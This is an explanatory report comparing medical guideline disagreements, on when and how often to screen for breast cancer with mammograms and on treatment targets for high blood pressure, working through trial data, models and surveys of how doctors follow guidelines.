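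There is even less evidence on how often to screen. No trial had compared yearly with two-yearly screening, so the USPSTF looked at two older trials that compared yearly with three-yearly screening. A Finnish trial of 14,765 women in their forties screened those born in even years annually and those born in odd years every third year, and found similar death rates in the two groups. A British trial of 76,022 women found more cancers through screening in the yearly group, but after three years the total number of cancers was about the same in both groups, and the tumours in the yearly group were no smaller or less advanced. Yearly screening did reduce the number of cancers found between scans, from 2.70 to 1.84 per 1,000 women.

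Those results count against yearly screening, but registry data are more mixed. The ACS commissioned an analysis of such data for its 2015 guideline, according to the abstract of *Breast Cancer Screening for Women at Average Risk* (2015). In the registry study that the USPSTF cites, with 15,440 women, the screening interval made no significant difference in any age group to the risk of a cancer of stage IIB or higher. (Such a tumour is large or has usually reached the lymph nodes.) Among women who had not reached menopause, however, those screened every two years had a 28 percent higher risk of such a cancer than those screened yearly. This finding may be chance, because the study did not correct for multiple comparisons and the margin of error ran from 1 to 63 percent. It does fit the ACS's schedule, which moves from yearly mammograms to one every two years at 55, when most women are past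 menopause.

### Working through the models

Four of the six teams that modelled screening schedules for the USPSTF also modelled Black women separately. The USPSTF published these estimates per 1,000 women screened every two years until age 74, compared with no screening.

| Per 1,000 women | All, from 50 | All, from 40 | Extra | Black women, from 50 | Black women, from 40 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
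| Mammograms | 11,208 | 16,116 | 4,908 | 10,905 | 15,801 | 4,896 |
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 6.7 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| Life-years gained | 120.8 | 165.2 | 44.4 | 176.7 | 228.9 | 52.2 |
| False positives | 873 | 1,376 | 503 | 814 | 1,253 | 439 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 12 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 2 |

The extra deaths averted do not equal the difference between the columns beside them because each team calculated its own difference and the USPSTF reported the middle one.

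Starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 1.3 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women, so about 770 women have to start at 40 to prevent one death. Those 770 women have about 3,800 more mammograms and 390 more false positives, and one or two of them are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Among Black women, about 560 have to start at 40 to prevent one death, with about 240 more false positives. The average gain is 16 days of life per woman, but a very few women gain decades and nearly all the others gain nothing.

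The models estimate about 130 false positives for each death averted by screening from 50 to 74, and about three times as many for each death averted by adding the forties. Overdiagnosis is no higher for the added decade, at about 1.5 cases per death averted compared with 1.8 from 50 onward, although the models disagree about the first figure, and their estimates of the extra cases range from 0 to 4 per 1,000 women. Someone worried about false alarms therefore has a good reason to object to screening in the forties in particular, while someone worried mainly about unnecessary cancer treatment has little.

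The modelling gives no special support to starting at 45. Trentham-Dietz and colleagues estimated that starting at that age would avert 7.5 deaths per 1,000 women, about midway between the figures for 40 and 50. The benefit rises steadily as the starting age falls, with no jump at any particular age.

The estimates are also somewhat generous, because the models assume that every woman attends every scan and promptly gets the follow-up and treatment she needs. This matters most for Black women, who report having mammograms at least as often as other women (84.5 percent in the past two years, against 78 percent for all women) but face more delays in diagnosis and treatment. Several commenters on the USPSTF's draft argued that starting screening earlier would not fix these delays. The panel agreed that better follow-up was needed but said the earlier start would still help.

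### How the same models support two schedules

The ACR and the USPSTF both draw on these models, which were developed by a network funded by the National Cancer Institute, but they recommend different schedules because they have different aims. If the aim is to avert as many breast cancer deaths as possible, the best schedule is the one with the most scans, which among those under discussion is every year from 40. *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward*, a joint reply to the ACP from the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging, makes this argument and adds that the USPSTF and the ACS agree about which schedule saves the most lives. That is correct as a statement about the models.

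The USPSTF concluded that screening every two years gives more life-years and a larger fall in deaths per mammogram than screening every year, and a better balance of benefit against harm. Annual screening from 40 to 74 would raise false positives and overdiagnosis by about half, from 1,376 to about 2,060 false positives and from 14 to 21 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women.

A simple sum shows how the choice depends on values. Let N be the number of false positives that a person considers as bad as one death from breast cancer. Leaving overdiagnosis aside,

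net value of a schedule = deaths averted − (false positives ÷ N)

If N is the number of false alarms a woman would accept to prevent one death, starting at 50 is better than no screening when 6.7 is greater than 873 ÷ N, or N is above about 130. Adding the forties is worthwhile when 1.3 is greater than 503 ÷ N, or N is above about 390. A woman who would accept 200 false alarms should therefore start at 50, and one who would accept 1,000 should start at 40. The case for annual screening gets stronger as N rises further. No guideline body publishes its N, and a panel would also have to put a weight on overdiagnosis.

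A policy of averting as many deaths as possible would not stop at a yearly scan from 40, because scans every six months from 35 would presumably find some cancers earlier still. The ACR does not recommend that for women at average risk, so it too must be weighing something against the deaths averted, whether harm, cost or the lack of trials in women under 39. The disagreement is about how much weight the harms deserve.

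### How the American College of Physicians arrived at 50

The ACP wrote what it calls a guidance statement instead of commissioning its own review of the trials. For such a statement, its committee collects other bodies' guidelines, keeps those it rates as high in quality, and forms its own advice from them and the evidence behind them. This avoids repeating a review that somebody has already done well, but the result depends on which guidelines the committee admits.

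In its 2026 guidance, the ACP excluded the two best-known US guidelines that favour yearly screening, those of the ACS and the ACR. Crandall, who chairs the ACP's committee, gave the reasons in Healio's *ACP issues new guidance on breast cancer screening* (2026). The ACS guideline dated from 2015, and the committee treats guidelines more than five years old as expired. The ACR's advice was not based on a systematic review, which the accepted definition of a guideline requires.

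The second reason is stronger. The ACS and USPSTF guidelines are based on the same trials, and the USPSTF's pooled analysis of them is about ten years old, so a five-year limit makes less sense here than in a field where the evidence changes quickly. The ACS had also commissioned a systematic review. Still, the exclusion probably did not decide the starting age, because the ACP's previous statement, in 2019, did take the ACS guideline into account, according to AAFP's *Breast Cancer Screening*, and it also chose 50.

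The committee included the USPSTF's guideline in its review but departed from it on women in their forties. The difference may be partly due to cost, which the ACP considered and the USPSTF does not, according to Crandall. It may also reflect how the committee read the benefit. Qaseem, the ACP's chief scientific officer, told Swift that doctors should explain the "small absolute reduction in mortality but no difference in advanced breast cancers". Crandall did not deny that mammograms help women in their forties, but described "a narrower balance" between benefit and harm at that age, as Daily Sabah's *What women should know about shifting mammogram advice* reported.

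The ACP's advice is almost exactly what the USPSTF recommended in 2016. It differs from the USPSTF's current advice mainly in the default. A 42-year-old woman who wants a mammogram gets one every two years under either guideline. If she has no preference, a doctor following the USPSTF recommends the scan, while a doctor following the ACP explains the arguments on both sides and waits for her to decide.

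### The radiologists' reply and the figure of 10,000 deaths

The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging asked the ACP to defer to breast cancer specialists, and warned that screening only women aged 50 to 74, every other year, might lead to "up to 10,000 additional, and unnecessary, breast cancer deaths" in the US each year. Ten thousand deaths would equal nearly a quarter of the 43,170 breast cancer deaths among American women in 2023.

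The endnote for this figure cites a 2011 paper by Hendrick and Helvie that criticised the USPSTF's 2009 advice. They used an earlier generation of the same network's models to compare yearly mammograms from age 40 to 84 with mammograms every two years from 50 to 74. For American women then in their thirties, they projected that the yearly schedule would save about 100,000 more lives if every woman kept to it, and about 65,000 more if attendance stayed at 65 percent. These women span ten birth years, so the totals are about 10,000 and 6,500 per birth year. The ACR's "up to 10,000" apparently assumes full attendance.

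The comparison does not match the ACP's advice very well either. Hendrick and Helvie's less intensive schedule has no screening before 50 or after 74, whereas the ACP tells doctors to screen any woman in her forties who wants it and to discuss stopping with those over 74. The newer models also suggest that the starting age accounts for only part of the gap. About two million American women turn 40 each year, and at 1.3 deaths per 1,000, screening all of them from 40 instead of 50 would eventually avert about 2,600 deaths for each year's group. The rest of the 10,000 has to come from yearly scans and screening after 74, for which there is less evidence. The 10,000 figure is a reasonable upper limit for what the most intensive schedule could achieve under the old models, but it is not a forecast of the effect of the ACP's guidance.

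The reply is stronger on false positives. Most of them end with another X-ray or an ultrasound rather than a biopsy. In the registry study that the USPSTF cites, 36 percent of women screened every two years with three-dimensional mammograms had at least one false positive over ten years, but only about 7 percent had a biopsy that found no cancer. With yearly screening, the figures were 50 and 11 percent. A panel that counts all false positives alike will make screening look more harmful than one that mainly counts biopsies.

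The ACR estimates that 10 percent or less of breast cancers are overdiagnosed, while the USPSTF estimates 11 to 19 percent, based on the trials best suited to measuring overdiagnosis. In its reply, the ACR also says that regular mammograms cut the risk of dying from breast cancer nearly in half, a much larger effect than the trials found. That figure comes from studies that compared women who attended screening with women who did not. Women who attend tend to be healthier and better cared for in other ways, which exaggerates the benefit. The trials understate the benefit for women who attend, because they count every woman invited, including those who never came. The true effect for a woman who attends regularly is probably somewhere between the two.

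### The American Cancer Society's objection to shared decision-making

Smith, the ACS's senior vice president for early cancer detection science, also objected to the ACP's recommendation of shared decision-making for women in their forties. In shared decision-making, the clinician and patient choose together after discussing benefits, harms and the patient's preferences. Smith told Healio that doctors associate it with tests of doubtful value, such as prostate cancer screening, and that by recommending it the ACP had "cast doubt on the value of breast cancer screening". Smith prefers what the ACS calls informed decision-making, in which the doctor explains why the test is beneficial and what to expect, and the woman can still decline.

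The distinction is real, because a doctor can either present the choice as open or treat the scan as the right choice unless the woman objects. Whether women in their forties should get the second kind of conversation depends on how sure one is of the benefit, and the trials leave room for doubt. Smith's objection fits poorly with the American Cancer Society (ACS)'s own guideline, which gives women between 40 and 44 "the option" of starting. For a woman of 42, the ACS and the ACP differ mainly over whether she should be screened every year or every two years if she starts. They conflict more plainly over a woman of 47, whom the ACS advises to have a mammogram every year.

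### Dense breasts and women over 74

More than 40 percent of women screened have dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram. The ACP advises doctors to consider adding three-dimensional mammograms for these women but not MRI or ultrasound. The ACR considers this advice out of step with current research. The USPSTF and the ACS both say there is not enough evidence to advise for or against MRI, and the USPSTF makes no recommendation on ultrasound either. In the interview with Healio, Smith went further than the ACS's published position and said that these women "need supplemental imaging".

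The best evidence is DENSE, a randomised trial that the USPSTF describes. It offered an additional MRI scan to women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. Cancers appeared between screening rounds in 2.2 per 1,000 women offered MRI and 4.7 per 1,000 women not offered it. Of every 1,000 women scanned, 80 had a false positive and 63 had a biopsy. The drop in cancers between rounds is promising, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die. The ACP's recommendation also covers women whose breasts are dense but not extremely so, whom the trial did not include.

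The trials left out women aged 75 or over, and researchers partly filled that gap by using the Medicare records of about a million women to imitate a trial. Among women aged 70 to 74, those who continued yearly mammograms had a 22 percent lower risk of dying from breast cancer than those who stopped at 70. From 75 to 84, continuing made no difference to deaths but led to more diagnoses. By contrast, the USPSTF's models estimated that continuing to 79 would avert 0.8 more deaths per 1,000 women. The ACS uses life expectancy instead of an age limit, and one advantage is that a healthy woman of 76 and a frail one of 72 get different advice.

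Healio also mentions a study in which women diagnosed at 80 or older were over 70 percent less likely to die if they had had a mammogram within the previous two years. This is weak evidence for screening at that age, because screening tends to find slow-growing cancers and doctors are more likely to send healthy patients for it. The screened women would probably have done better even if screening didn't help.

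### The WISDOM trial: screening by personal risk

*Routine Breast Cancer Screening in Average-Risk Women Younger Than 50 Years* notes that age is still the main factor in deciding when women at average risk start screening. Esserman, a breast surgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, asked the Associated Press how it could make sense to screen everybody the same way when breast cancer "is not one disease". Esserman leads WISDOM, a trial testing screening based on individual risk. The trial was still under way when the USPSTF issued its recommendation in 2024, and the panel had found no evidence on the benefits or harms of that approach.

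WISDOM reported its main results in December 2025. It randomly assigned about 28,000 women aged 40 to 74 either to a yearly mammogram or to a schedule based on their risk, estimated from genetic tests, family history, breast density and other factors. Women at the highest risk, about 2 percent of the risk-based group, alternated between a mammogram and an MRI every six months. Another 8 percent had a mammogram every year, and most of the rest had one every two years. About a quarter of the group, all in their forties, had none until they turned 50 or their estimated five-year risk of breast cancer reached 1.3 percent, roughly that of an average woman of 50.

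After about five years, women screened by risk had 30 cancers of stage IIB or higher per 100,000 women per year, compared with 48 among women screened yearly. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test only whether screening by risk was meaningfully worse, and the results showed that it was not. Screening by risk was also meant to reduce the number of biopsies, but it did not.

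The WISDOM result weakens the case for screening every woman yearly from 40, since many women in the risk-based group had far fewer mammograms without a rise in advanced cancers. It doesn't settle whether the USPSTF or the ACP is right, because no group in the trial had a mammogram every two years from 40 regardless of risk. The trial also didn't measure deaths, and only a few dozen advanced cancers occurred. Its most immediate use may be to help doctors discuss risk with women in their forties, as the ACP recommends. The ACP doesn't name a risk level at which screening should begin, and WISDOM tested a specific one.

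## Blood pressure: treat to below 130 or below 140

A blood pressure reading such as 136/78 gives the systolic pressure, measured in the arteries as the heart beats, followed by the diastolic pressure, measured between beats. Both are in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Guideline bodies agree that treatment should lower a systolic pressure of 160, because that prevents strokes, heart failure and deaths, but their targets are 10 to 20 points apart. They disagree despite having several large recent trials, whereas the mammogram panels had to rely on trials from decades ago.

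### Current targets by age

A treatment target is the blood pressure that treatment aims to get below. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) set their targets jointly in *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025). The European Society of Hypertension (ESH) set its targets in *2023 ESH Guidelines for the management of arterial hypertension* (Mancia, Kreutz and colleagues, 2023). The European Society of Cardiology (ESC), which used to write its guideline jointly with the ESH, published its own in 2024.

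| Guideline body | Age 18 to 64 | Age 65 to 79 | Age 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA (2025) | Below 130/80, with encouragement to get below 120 systolic | Same | Same |
| ESC (2024) | 120 to 129 systolic, 70 to 79 diastolic | Same | Same until 84; from 85, consider a looser target such as below 140 systolic |
| ESH (2023) | Below 130/80 | Below 140/80; below 130/80 is an option if the patient tolerates it well | 140 to 150 systolic; 130 to 139 is an option if the patient tolerates it well |
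| AAFP (2022) | Below 140/90 | Below 140/90 | Below 140/90 |
| NICE | Below 140/90 | Below 140/90 | Below 150/90 |

The ESC row comes from *Debate on the 2025 Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management* (Lauder, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows come from *BP Target Should Be a Shared Decision That Balances Benefits and Harms* (Ebell and Slawson, 2025), an editorial in the journal of the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). NICE is the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The AAFP adds that doctors can consider 135/85 to prevent heart attacks, though it expects no effect on deaths. The American and European heart and hypertension societies also tell doctors to adjust the target for people who are very frail or near the end of life.

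Published comparisons of these targets sometimes disagree, especially about the ESH's. Ebell and Slawson list it as below 130/80 up to age 79 and below 140/80 after that, citing a shorter edition from 2024. The full guideline, by Mancia and colleagues, sets a first goal of below 140/80 for people aged 65 to 79, then a lower one to try if treatment goes well. It sets a separate goal of 140 to 150 systolic for people of that age with isolated systolic hypertension, in which only the higher number is raised. A table with one cell per age group cannot include all of this. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* (Flacco, Minoia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 guidelines, reports the ACC/AHA's 2025 target as below 120/80 for everyone with hypertension, but the ACC/AHA only encourages doctors to get patients' blood pressure that low.

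### Definition, starting level and target

Each guideline body sets three blood pressure numbers, which news reports often treat as one. The first defines hypertension, the second is the level at which a doctor should prescribe drugs, and the third is the target once treatment has begun.

| | ACC/AHA | ESC | ESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension begins at | 130/80 | 140/90 | 140/90 |
| Drugs for nearly everyone from | 140/90 | 140/90 | 140/90, or 160 systolic from age 80 |
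| Drugs from 130/80 for | People at raised risk, at once; everyone else if 3 to 6 months of lifestyle changes fail | People at raised risk, if 3 months of lifestyle changes fail | People with a history of cardiovascular disease, mainly of the heart's arteries |
| Usual target under 65 | Below 130/80 | 120 to 129 / 70 to 79 | Below 130/80 |

The ACC/AHA and the ESC define "raised risk" differently. The ACC/AHA includes people with cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, plus anyone whose ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event is at least 7.5 percent on the PREVENT calculator. The ESC uses a different calculator and a cutoff of 10 percent, or 5 percent if other factors add to the risk.

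If a healthy 45-year-old man has a reading of 134/82 and a low estimated risk, the ACC/AHA would call this stage 1 hypertension and recommend a drug if six months of diet and exercise did not bring it below 130/80. The ESC would call it "elevated" and the ESH "high-normal", and neither would recommend a drug. If he had instead started at 150/95 and a drug had brought him to 134/82, all three bodies would recommend lowering his blood pressure further. They disagree about whether to start a drug at 134/82 but agree that a man already taking one should go lower, which a comparison of their definitions alone would not show.

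According to Lauder and colleagues, the ACC/AHA's 2017 decision to define hypertension as 130/80 or above raised the share of American adults with the condition from 32 to 46 percent. About one in ten people with the label were supposed to change their habits without taking drugs. Lauder and colleagues support low targets, but they prefer the old definition of 140/90 because the label can affect insurance premiums and how people see their own health. Any cutoff is arbitrary, since risk rises steadily with pressure. Flacco and colleagues note that the cutoff was 160/95 in the late 1970s.

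### What SPRINT tested

The main evidence for the low targets comes from the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT), which reported in 2015. The trial enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had a systolic pressure of at least 130 and a high risk of cardiovascular disease. It excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke. Participants were randomly assigned to a target of below 120 or below 140. Systolic pressure averaged about 121 in the intensive group and about 136 in the standard group.

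The main outcome combined heart attacks and other acute coronary problems, strokes, heart failure and deaths from cardiovascular causes. It occurred in 1.65 percent of the intensive group per year and 2.19 percent of the standard group, a relative reduction of about a quarter. The absolute difference is 0.54 events per 100 people per year. To turn that into the number of people a doctor must treat to avoid one event, divide 100 by the difference:

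100 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 185 people treated for one year

Over the trial's 3.3 years, the number needed to treat is about 56, or 18 fewer events per 1,000 people. Ebell and Slawson give similar figures for single outcomes, which convert as follows.

| Over 3.3 years, per 1,000 people with the lower target | Change | People treated per case avoided or caused |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 12 fewer | 83 |
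| Heart failure | 8 fewer | 125 |
| Acute kidney injury or failure | 16 more | 62 |
| Low blood pressure | 10 more | 100 |
| Electrolyte abnormalities | 7 more | 142 |
| Fainting | 5 more | 200 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in heart attacks or strokes, which is surprising for a treatment that doctors use largely to prevent strokes. The trial may have been too small to detect a reduction in strokes, since later trials did find one.

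The 18 fewer cardiovascular events and the 38 more harms cannot be compared directly, because one person can have several of the harms and a raised blood test result is not as bad as a stroke. On the other hand, trials usually combine the benefits into one figure and list the harms one by one, which makes each harm look small. Townsend (2025), who argued against the 2025 guideline in an article paired with one of the same title by Lauder and colleagues, would have liked trials to combine the adverse events too.

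### A reading of 130 in a trial and in a clinic

SPRINT's staff had each patient sit alone in a quiet room for five minutes. An automatic cuff then took three readings on a bare arm, a minute apart, and the staff recorded the average. Ebell and Slawson estimate that this takes eight to ten minutes per patient, which few clinics can spare.

Shortcuts in measuring blood pressure raise the reading. A cuff over a sleeve, a cuff of the wrong size, an arm in the wrong position or a single measurement can each add 4 to 8 mm Hg to the systolic reading. In a study of 3,074 SPRINT participants, more than 80 percent of the readings from their ordinary clinics were higher than the trial's own. Townsend estimates that usual measurement gives readings about 10 mm Hg systolic and 7 diastolic higher, on average, than careful measurement. Poor technique is very common. Townsend helped test 159 US medical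 students who said they had learned to take blood pressure, and only one did all eleven steps correctly, while the average was four.

SPRINT's comparison holds despite these errors, because both groups were measured with the same care, but its readings can't be applied directly to ordinary clinics. If we add Townsend's 10 points, SPRINT's intensive group would have averaged about 131 in an ordinary clinic and its standard group about 146. A family doctor who takes one quick reading and aims for below 140 may therefore be treating about as hard as a cardiologist who measures carefully and aims for below 130. Part of the conflict between the AAFP and the ACC/AHA could disappear if everyone measured the same way.

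The 10-point gap is an average, though, and it varies a great deal between patients. A doctor who subtracted 10 from every quick reading would leave some people with dangerously high pressure untreated. Better measurement, in the clinic or at home, is the only real fix. The ACC/AHA tells doctors to average at least two readings on at least two visits before deciding whether a patient has reached the target.

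### How one trial supported opposite advice in 2017

Two years after SPRINT, the ACP and the AAFP jointly recommended a systolic target of below 150 for most people aged 60 or over, with a lower one for some at high risk. In the same year the ACC/AHA set a target of below 130/80, which Flacco and colleagues say was based mainly on SPRINT. The two recommendations conflict. If a 65-year-old man on treatment had a systolic reading of 145, a doctor following the ACP would have left his treatment unchanged, while one following the ACC/AHA would have prescribed another drug.

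Both panels had access to SPRINT, and measurement explains only part of the difference between their recommendations. Adding 10 points to SPRINT's readings to correct for measurement puts its standard group at 146, which is within the ACP's target, yet that group did worse. A panel that accepted SPRINT in full and made this correction would have set a target near 130 or 140, so the ACP and the AAFP must have had other reasons for their recommendation.

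One was probably the question of whom SPRINT's results apply to. Its participants had a high risk of cardiovascular disease, while the ACP and the AAFP were advising on nearly everyone over 60. There was also a contrary result from ACCORD, a trial that had tested the same two targets in people with diabetes and found no significant difference in its main outcome. Townsend explains that this result is hard to interpret because the trial had far fewer events to compare than planned. The investigators had expected about 4 percent of the standard group to have an event each year, but only 2.09 percent did. A panel could therefore take ACCORD as evidence against low targets or as too small to tell, depending on how sceptical it was.

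The panels also differed over harms. SPRINT's extra kidney injuries and fainting matter more to a doctor whose older patients take many drugs and have nobody to check their blood tests than to a specialist who can see patients often. Panels have to judge how much such practical limits should affect their advice, because SPRINT's results can't settle it.

The gap has since narrowed. In 2022 the AAFP lowered its target to below 140/90 for adults of all ages.

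### The later trials and the Cochrane review

Jones and colleagues support the 2025 target with SPRINT, a meta-analysis and three newer trials from China. The table's last column is based on the assumption that each trial's yearly rates would hold for four years.

| Trial | Participants | Systolic targets | Systolic reached | Events per 100 people a year | Treated for 4 years per event avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
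| SPRINT | High risk, no diabetes | Below 120 or 140 | 121 and 136 | 1.65 and 2.19 | 46 |
| STEP | Aged 60 to 80 | 110 to 130 or 130 to 150 | 127.5 and 135.3 | 1.0 and 1.4 | 63 |
| BPROAD | Type 2 diabetes | Below 120 or 140 | 121.6 and 133.2 | 1.65 and 2.09 | 57 |
| ESPRIT | High risk, many with diabetes or an earlier stroke | Below 120 or 140 | 119.1 and 134.8 | 2.85 and 3.26 | 61 |

Each trial counted a slightly different set of events, so small differences in the last column mean little. The results are still impressively consistent, and BPROAD and ESPRIT cover the people SPRINT left out. STEP supports a target of below 130 but, as Townsend points out, provides little evidence about a target of 120, because its intensive group averaged 127.5.

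ESPRIT also had the most worrying result, which was for kidney outcomes. These were mostly defined by a lasting loss of function, and they occurred in 3 percent of the intensive group and 1.8 percent of the standard group. That is 12 more per 1,000 people, compared with 14 fewer cardiovascular events. Townsend notes that strokes and heart attacks normally count as serious adverse events, so a group with fewer of them should have fewer serious adverse events overall. In ESPRIT, the intensive group had 76 fewer people with a main-outcome event but only 12 fewer with a serious adverse event. Other serious adverse events may have made up the difference, though it could be chance.

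A 2020 Cochrane review of 11 trials with 38,688 participants, by contrast, concluded that the benefits of a lower target did not outweigh the harms. Ebell and Slawson report that the only significant benefit was three fewer strokes per 1,000 people over four years. About 30 more people per 1,000 fainted or had low blood pressure with symptoms. The review predates STEP, BPROAD and ESPRIT, so it is a weak basis for rejecting a 2025 guideline.

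Estimates of harm vary even more than estimates of benefit. For low blood pressure, the meta-analysis that Jones and colleagues cite found one extra case for every 508 people, SPRINT one for every 100, and the Cochrane review, which also counted fainting, about one for every 33. The definitions and periods differ, but how carefully investigators looked for cases must matter too. In BPROAD, only 8 of 6,414 people in the intensive group had low blood pressure with symptoms over about four years. Ebell and Slawson find this hard to believe and suspect undercounting.

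### Patients at lower risk

The relative benefit of treatment seems similar across risk levels, so people at lower risk gain less in absolute terms, while the harms may not fall in proportion. SPRINT's standard group had events at a rate of about 22 percent per decade, and the ACC/AHA's cutoff for raised risk is 7.5 percent. If a lower target cuts events by a quarter in both groups, a doctor would have to treat about 160 people at the cutoff for 3.3 years to avoid one event, compared with 56 at SPRINT's rate. At a ten-year risk of 3 percent, the number is about 400.

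No large trial has tested this in people at low risk. For them, Jones and colleagues rely on PREVER-Prevention, a Brazilian trial that gave 730 people with slightly raised blood pressure either a low-dose diuretic combination or a placebo for 18 months. The drugs delayed hypertension and reduced thickening of the heart muscle. There were only three heart attacks, two of them in the drug group, which is too few to show whether treatment prevents them.

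The ACC/AHA's grades only partly reflect this. For low-risk people whose blood pressure stays at 130/80 or above after lifestyle changes, the guideline strongly recommends starting a drug (class 1) but only weakly recommends aiming for below 130 (class 2b). Lauder and colleagues, who otherwise defend the guideline, think treating all these people could do more harm than good.

### The dispute over the 2025 guideline

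The case for lower targets starts from evidence that the risk of disease rises continuously with systolic pressure from about 90 upwards. Lauder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 613,815 people in which each 10-point reduction cut major cardiovascular events by 20 percent and deaths by 13 percent. NEJM Clinician judged that research since 2017 had only strengthened the case. Jones, who chaired the ACC/AHA panel, told Maxwell that the panel wanted primary care clinicians "to be more aggressive in managing blood pressure" (*New ACC/AHA Hypertension Guidelines Still Urge Early Treatment but With Some Twists*).

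The ESC reached a similar position by changing the default. Earlier European guidelines had doctors treat to a higher target first, then consider a lower one. McEvoy, who helped lead the 2024 guideline, described the change in the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC clinical practice guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure* (2024) as a move from "opting in" to "opting out" of intensive treatment.

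An old objection to lower targets is that very low pressure deprives the heart of blood. Several studies have found more deaths among treated patients with the lowest readings. Lauder and colleagues reply that these studies show only associations, which other differences between the patients could explain. Randomised comparisons avoid that problem, and in SPRINT the intensive group did better even among people who started with the lowest diastolic pressures. Mancia and colleagues accept that the observational studies cannot prove harm, but they advise against aiming below 120/70, partly because the evidence conflicts for people with a thickened heart muscle.

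Townsend mainly argues that lowering blood pressure brings diminishing returns. The risk of death from heart disease or stroke doubles with every 20-point rise in systolic pressure. Going from 160 to 140 therefore prevents about half as many deaths as going from 180 to 160, and going from 140 to 120 about a quarter as many. The burden of drugs and side effects does not fall in the same way.

Ebell and Slawson (December 2025) argue that the lower target should be at most a shared decision, and only for patients whose clinics measure blood pressure as the trials did. Their strongest point is that a doctor who aims for 130 using quick readings may unknowingly lower a patient's true pressure to 120 or less. They are less convincing on benefit, because they put BPROAD's gain at three fewer events per 1,000 people a year when its published rates give 4.4, and because they rely on the older Cochrane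 review.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Two of the Lauder article's four authors sat on the ESC's panel, and Ebell is an editor at the journal of the AAFP, whose target the editorial defends. Ebell and Slawson describe the split as specialists against generalists, which is roughly right, but the Society of General Internal Medicine and the American Geriatrics Society both endorsed the ACC/AHA guideline. The two sides are also closer than their recommended targets suggest. Jones and colleagues call for clinical judgment and shared decision-making in choosing how intensively to treat each patient, so much of the disagreement is over what a doctor should do when the patient has no strong view.

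### A patient of 72 at 136/78

Take a woman of 72 who is fit, has no diabetes and takes one blood pressure drug. Her reading is 136/78.

| Guideline body | Her target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA | Below 130/80 | Undertreated |
| ESC | 120 to 129 systolic | Undertreated |
| ESH | Below 140/80, then below 130/80 if she tolerates it | At her first target; more treatment is optional |
| AAFP | Below 140/90 | At target |
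| NICE | Below 140/90 | At target |

The ACC/AHA's advice to go lower is a strong recommendation if her ten-year risk is at least 7.5 percent, as it usually is at her age. Her doctor should first check whether 136 is accurate. If it came from one quick reading over a sleeve, careful measurement might give about 126. That would meet all five targets, and adding another drug would be a mistake.

If careful readings, repeated on another day and at home, also average 136, she closely resembles the standard group in STEP, which enrolled people aged 60 to 80 and kept that group at about 135. Bringing the intensive group to about 127 prevented roughly 13 events per 1,000 people over 3.3 years. If the result carries over to her, adding treatment gives her a little over a 1 percent chance of avoiding a stroke, heart attack or similar event in that time. She would also need another drug or a higher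 dose and more blood tests, and would have a somewhat higher chance of low blood pressure.

Her doctor can ask whether she gets dizzy on standing, has fallen recently or has poor kidney function, any of which would favour staying at 136. If she dreads a stroke and doesn't mind another pill, she has good reason to go lower. Her doctor can follow the AAFP, NICE and the ESH's first goal by leaving her treatment unchanged, or the ACC/AHA and the ESC by adding a drug, which is also consistent with the ESH.

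## What clinicians and patients do when guidelines disagree

Few doctors have time during a visit to work out why guideline bodies disagree, so they decide in other ways. Researchers have studied these decisions through surveys, interviews and medical records. Most of this research concerns mammograms.

### Which body doctors trust, and what they advise

In 2016, soon after the American Cancer Society (ACS) and the USPSTF had both reissued their advice, Radhakrishnan, Nowak and colleagues surveyed US doctors about mammograms (*Physician Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations Following Guideline Changes*, 2017). They mailed a questionnaire to 2,000 physicians picked at random from a national list. Of the 1,665 who were eligible because they gave primary or gynaecological care to women of 40 or over, 871 replied. The researchers asked whether each doctor typically recommended routine mammograms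 to women with no family history of breast cancer and no earlier breast problems, and which body's guidelines the doctor trusted most.

No more than about a quarter of the doctors trusted any one guideline body. The table shows how the doctors' advice varied with the body they trusted.

| Body trusted most | Share of doctors | Recommend at 40 to 44 | Recommend at 45 to 49 | Recommend at 75 and over |
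|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACOG | 26.0% | 92.9% | 95.6% | 78.3% |
| ACS | 23.8% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| USPSTF | 22.9% | 60.8% | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| All doctors in the survey | 100% | 81% | 88% | 67% |

Some of the 81 percent who recommended mammograms at 40 to 44 were following a guideline. At the time, ACOG and the American College of Radiology advised yearly mammograms from 40, according to *'Inexplicably,' doctors support breast screening at 40* (Yee, 2017), so doctors who trusted ACOG were mostly following its advice. But neither the ACS nor the USPSTF advised routine mammograms at that age, and about three-quarters of the doctors who trusted one of those two recommended them anyway. Some of these doctors may have discussed the choice with each woman and usually ended up ordering the scan. The researchers did not ask about such discussions, so the answers do not separate these doctors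 from those who recommended the scan to everyone.

The survey also can't show that trusting a body changes a doctor's advice, because a doctor who already believes in early screening has a reason to trust the body that agrees. Specialty may also influence both. *Scrutinizing screening* (Siedlikowski, Ells and Bartlett, 2018), a review of nine studies of how primary care doctors decide about mammograms, reports that gynaecologists were more likely than family doctors and internists to recommend screening at every age, and that they trust ACOG most. Internists were less likely than others to reply to the survey, so the true figure for all doctors may be a little below 81 percent.

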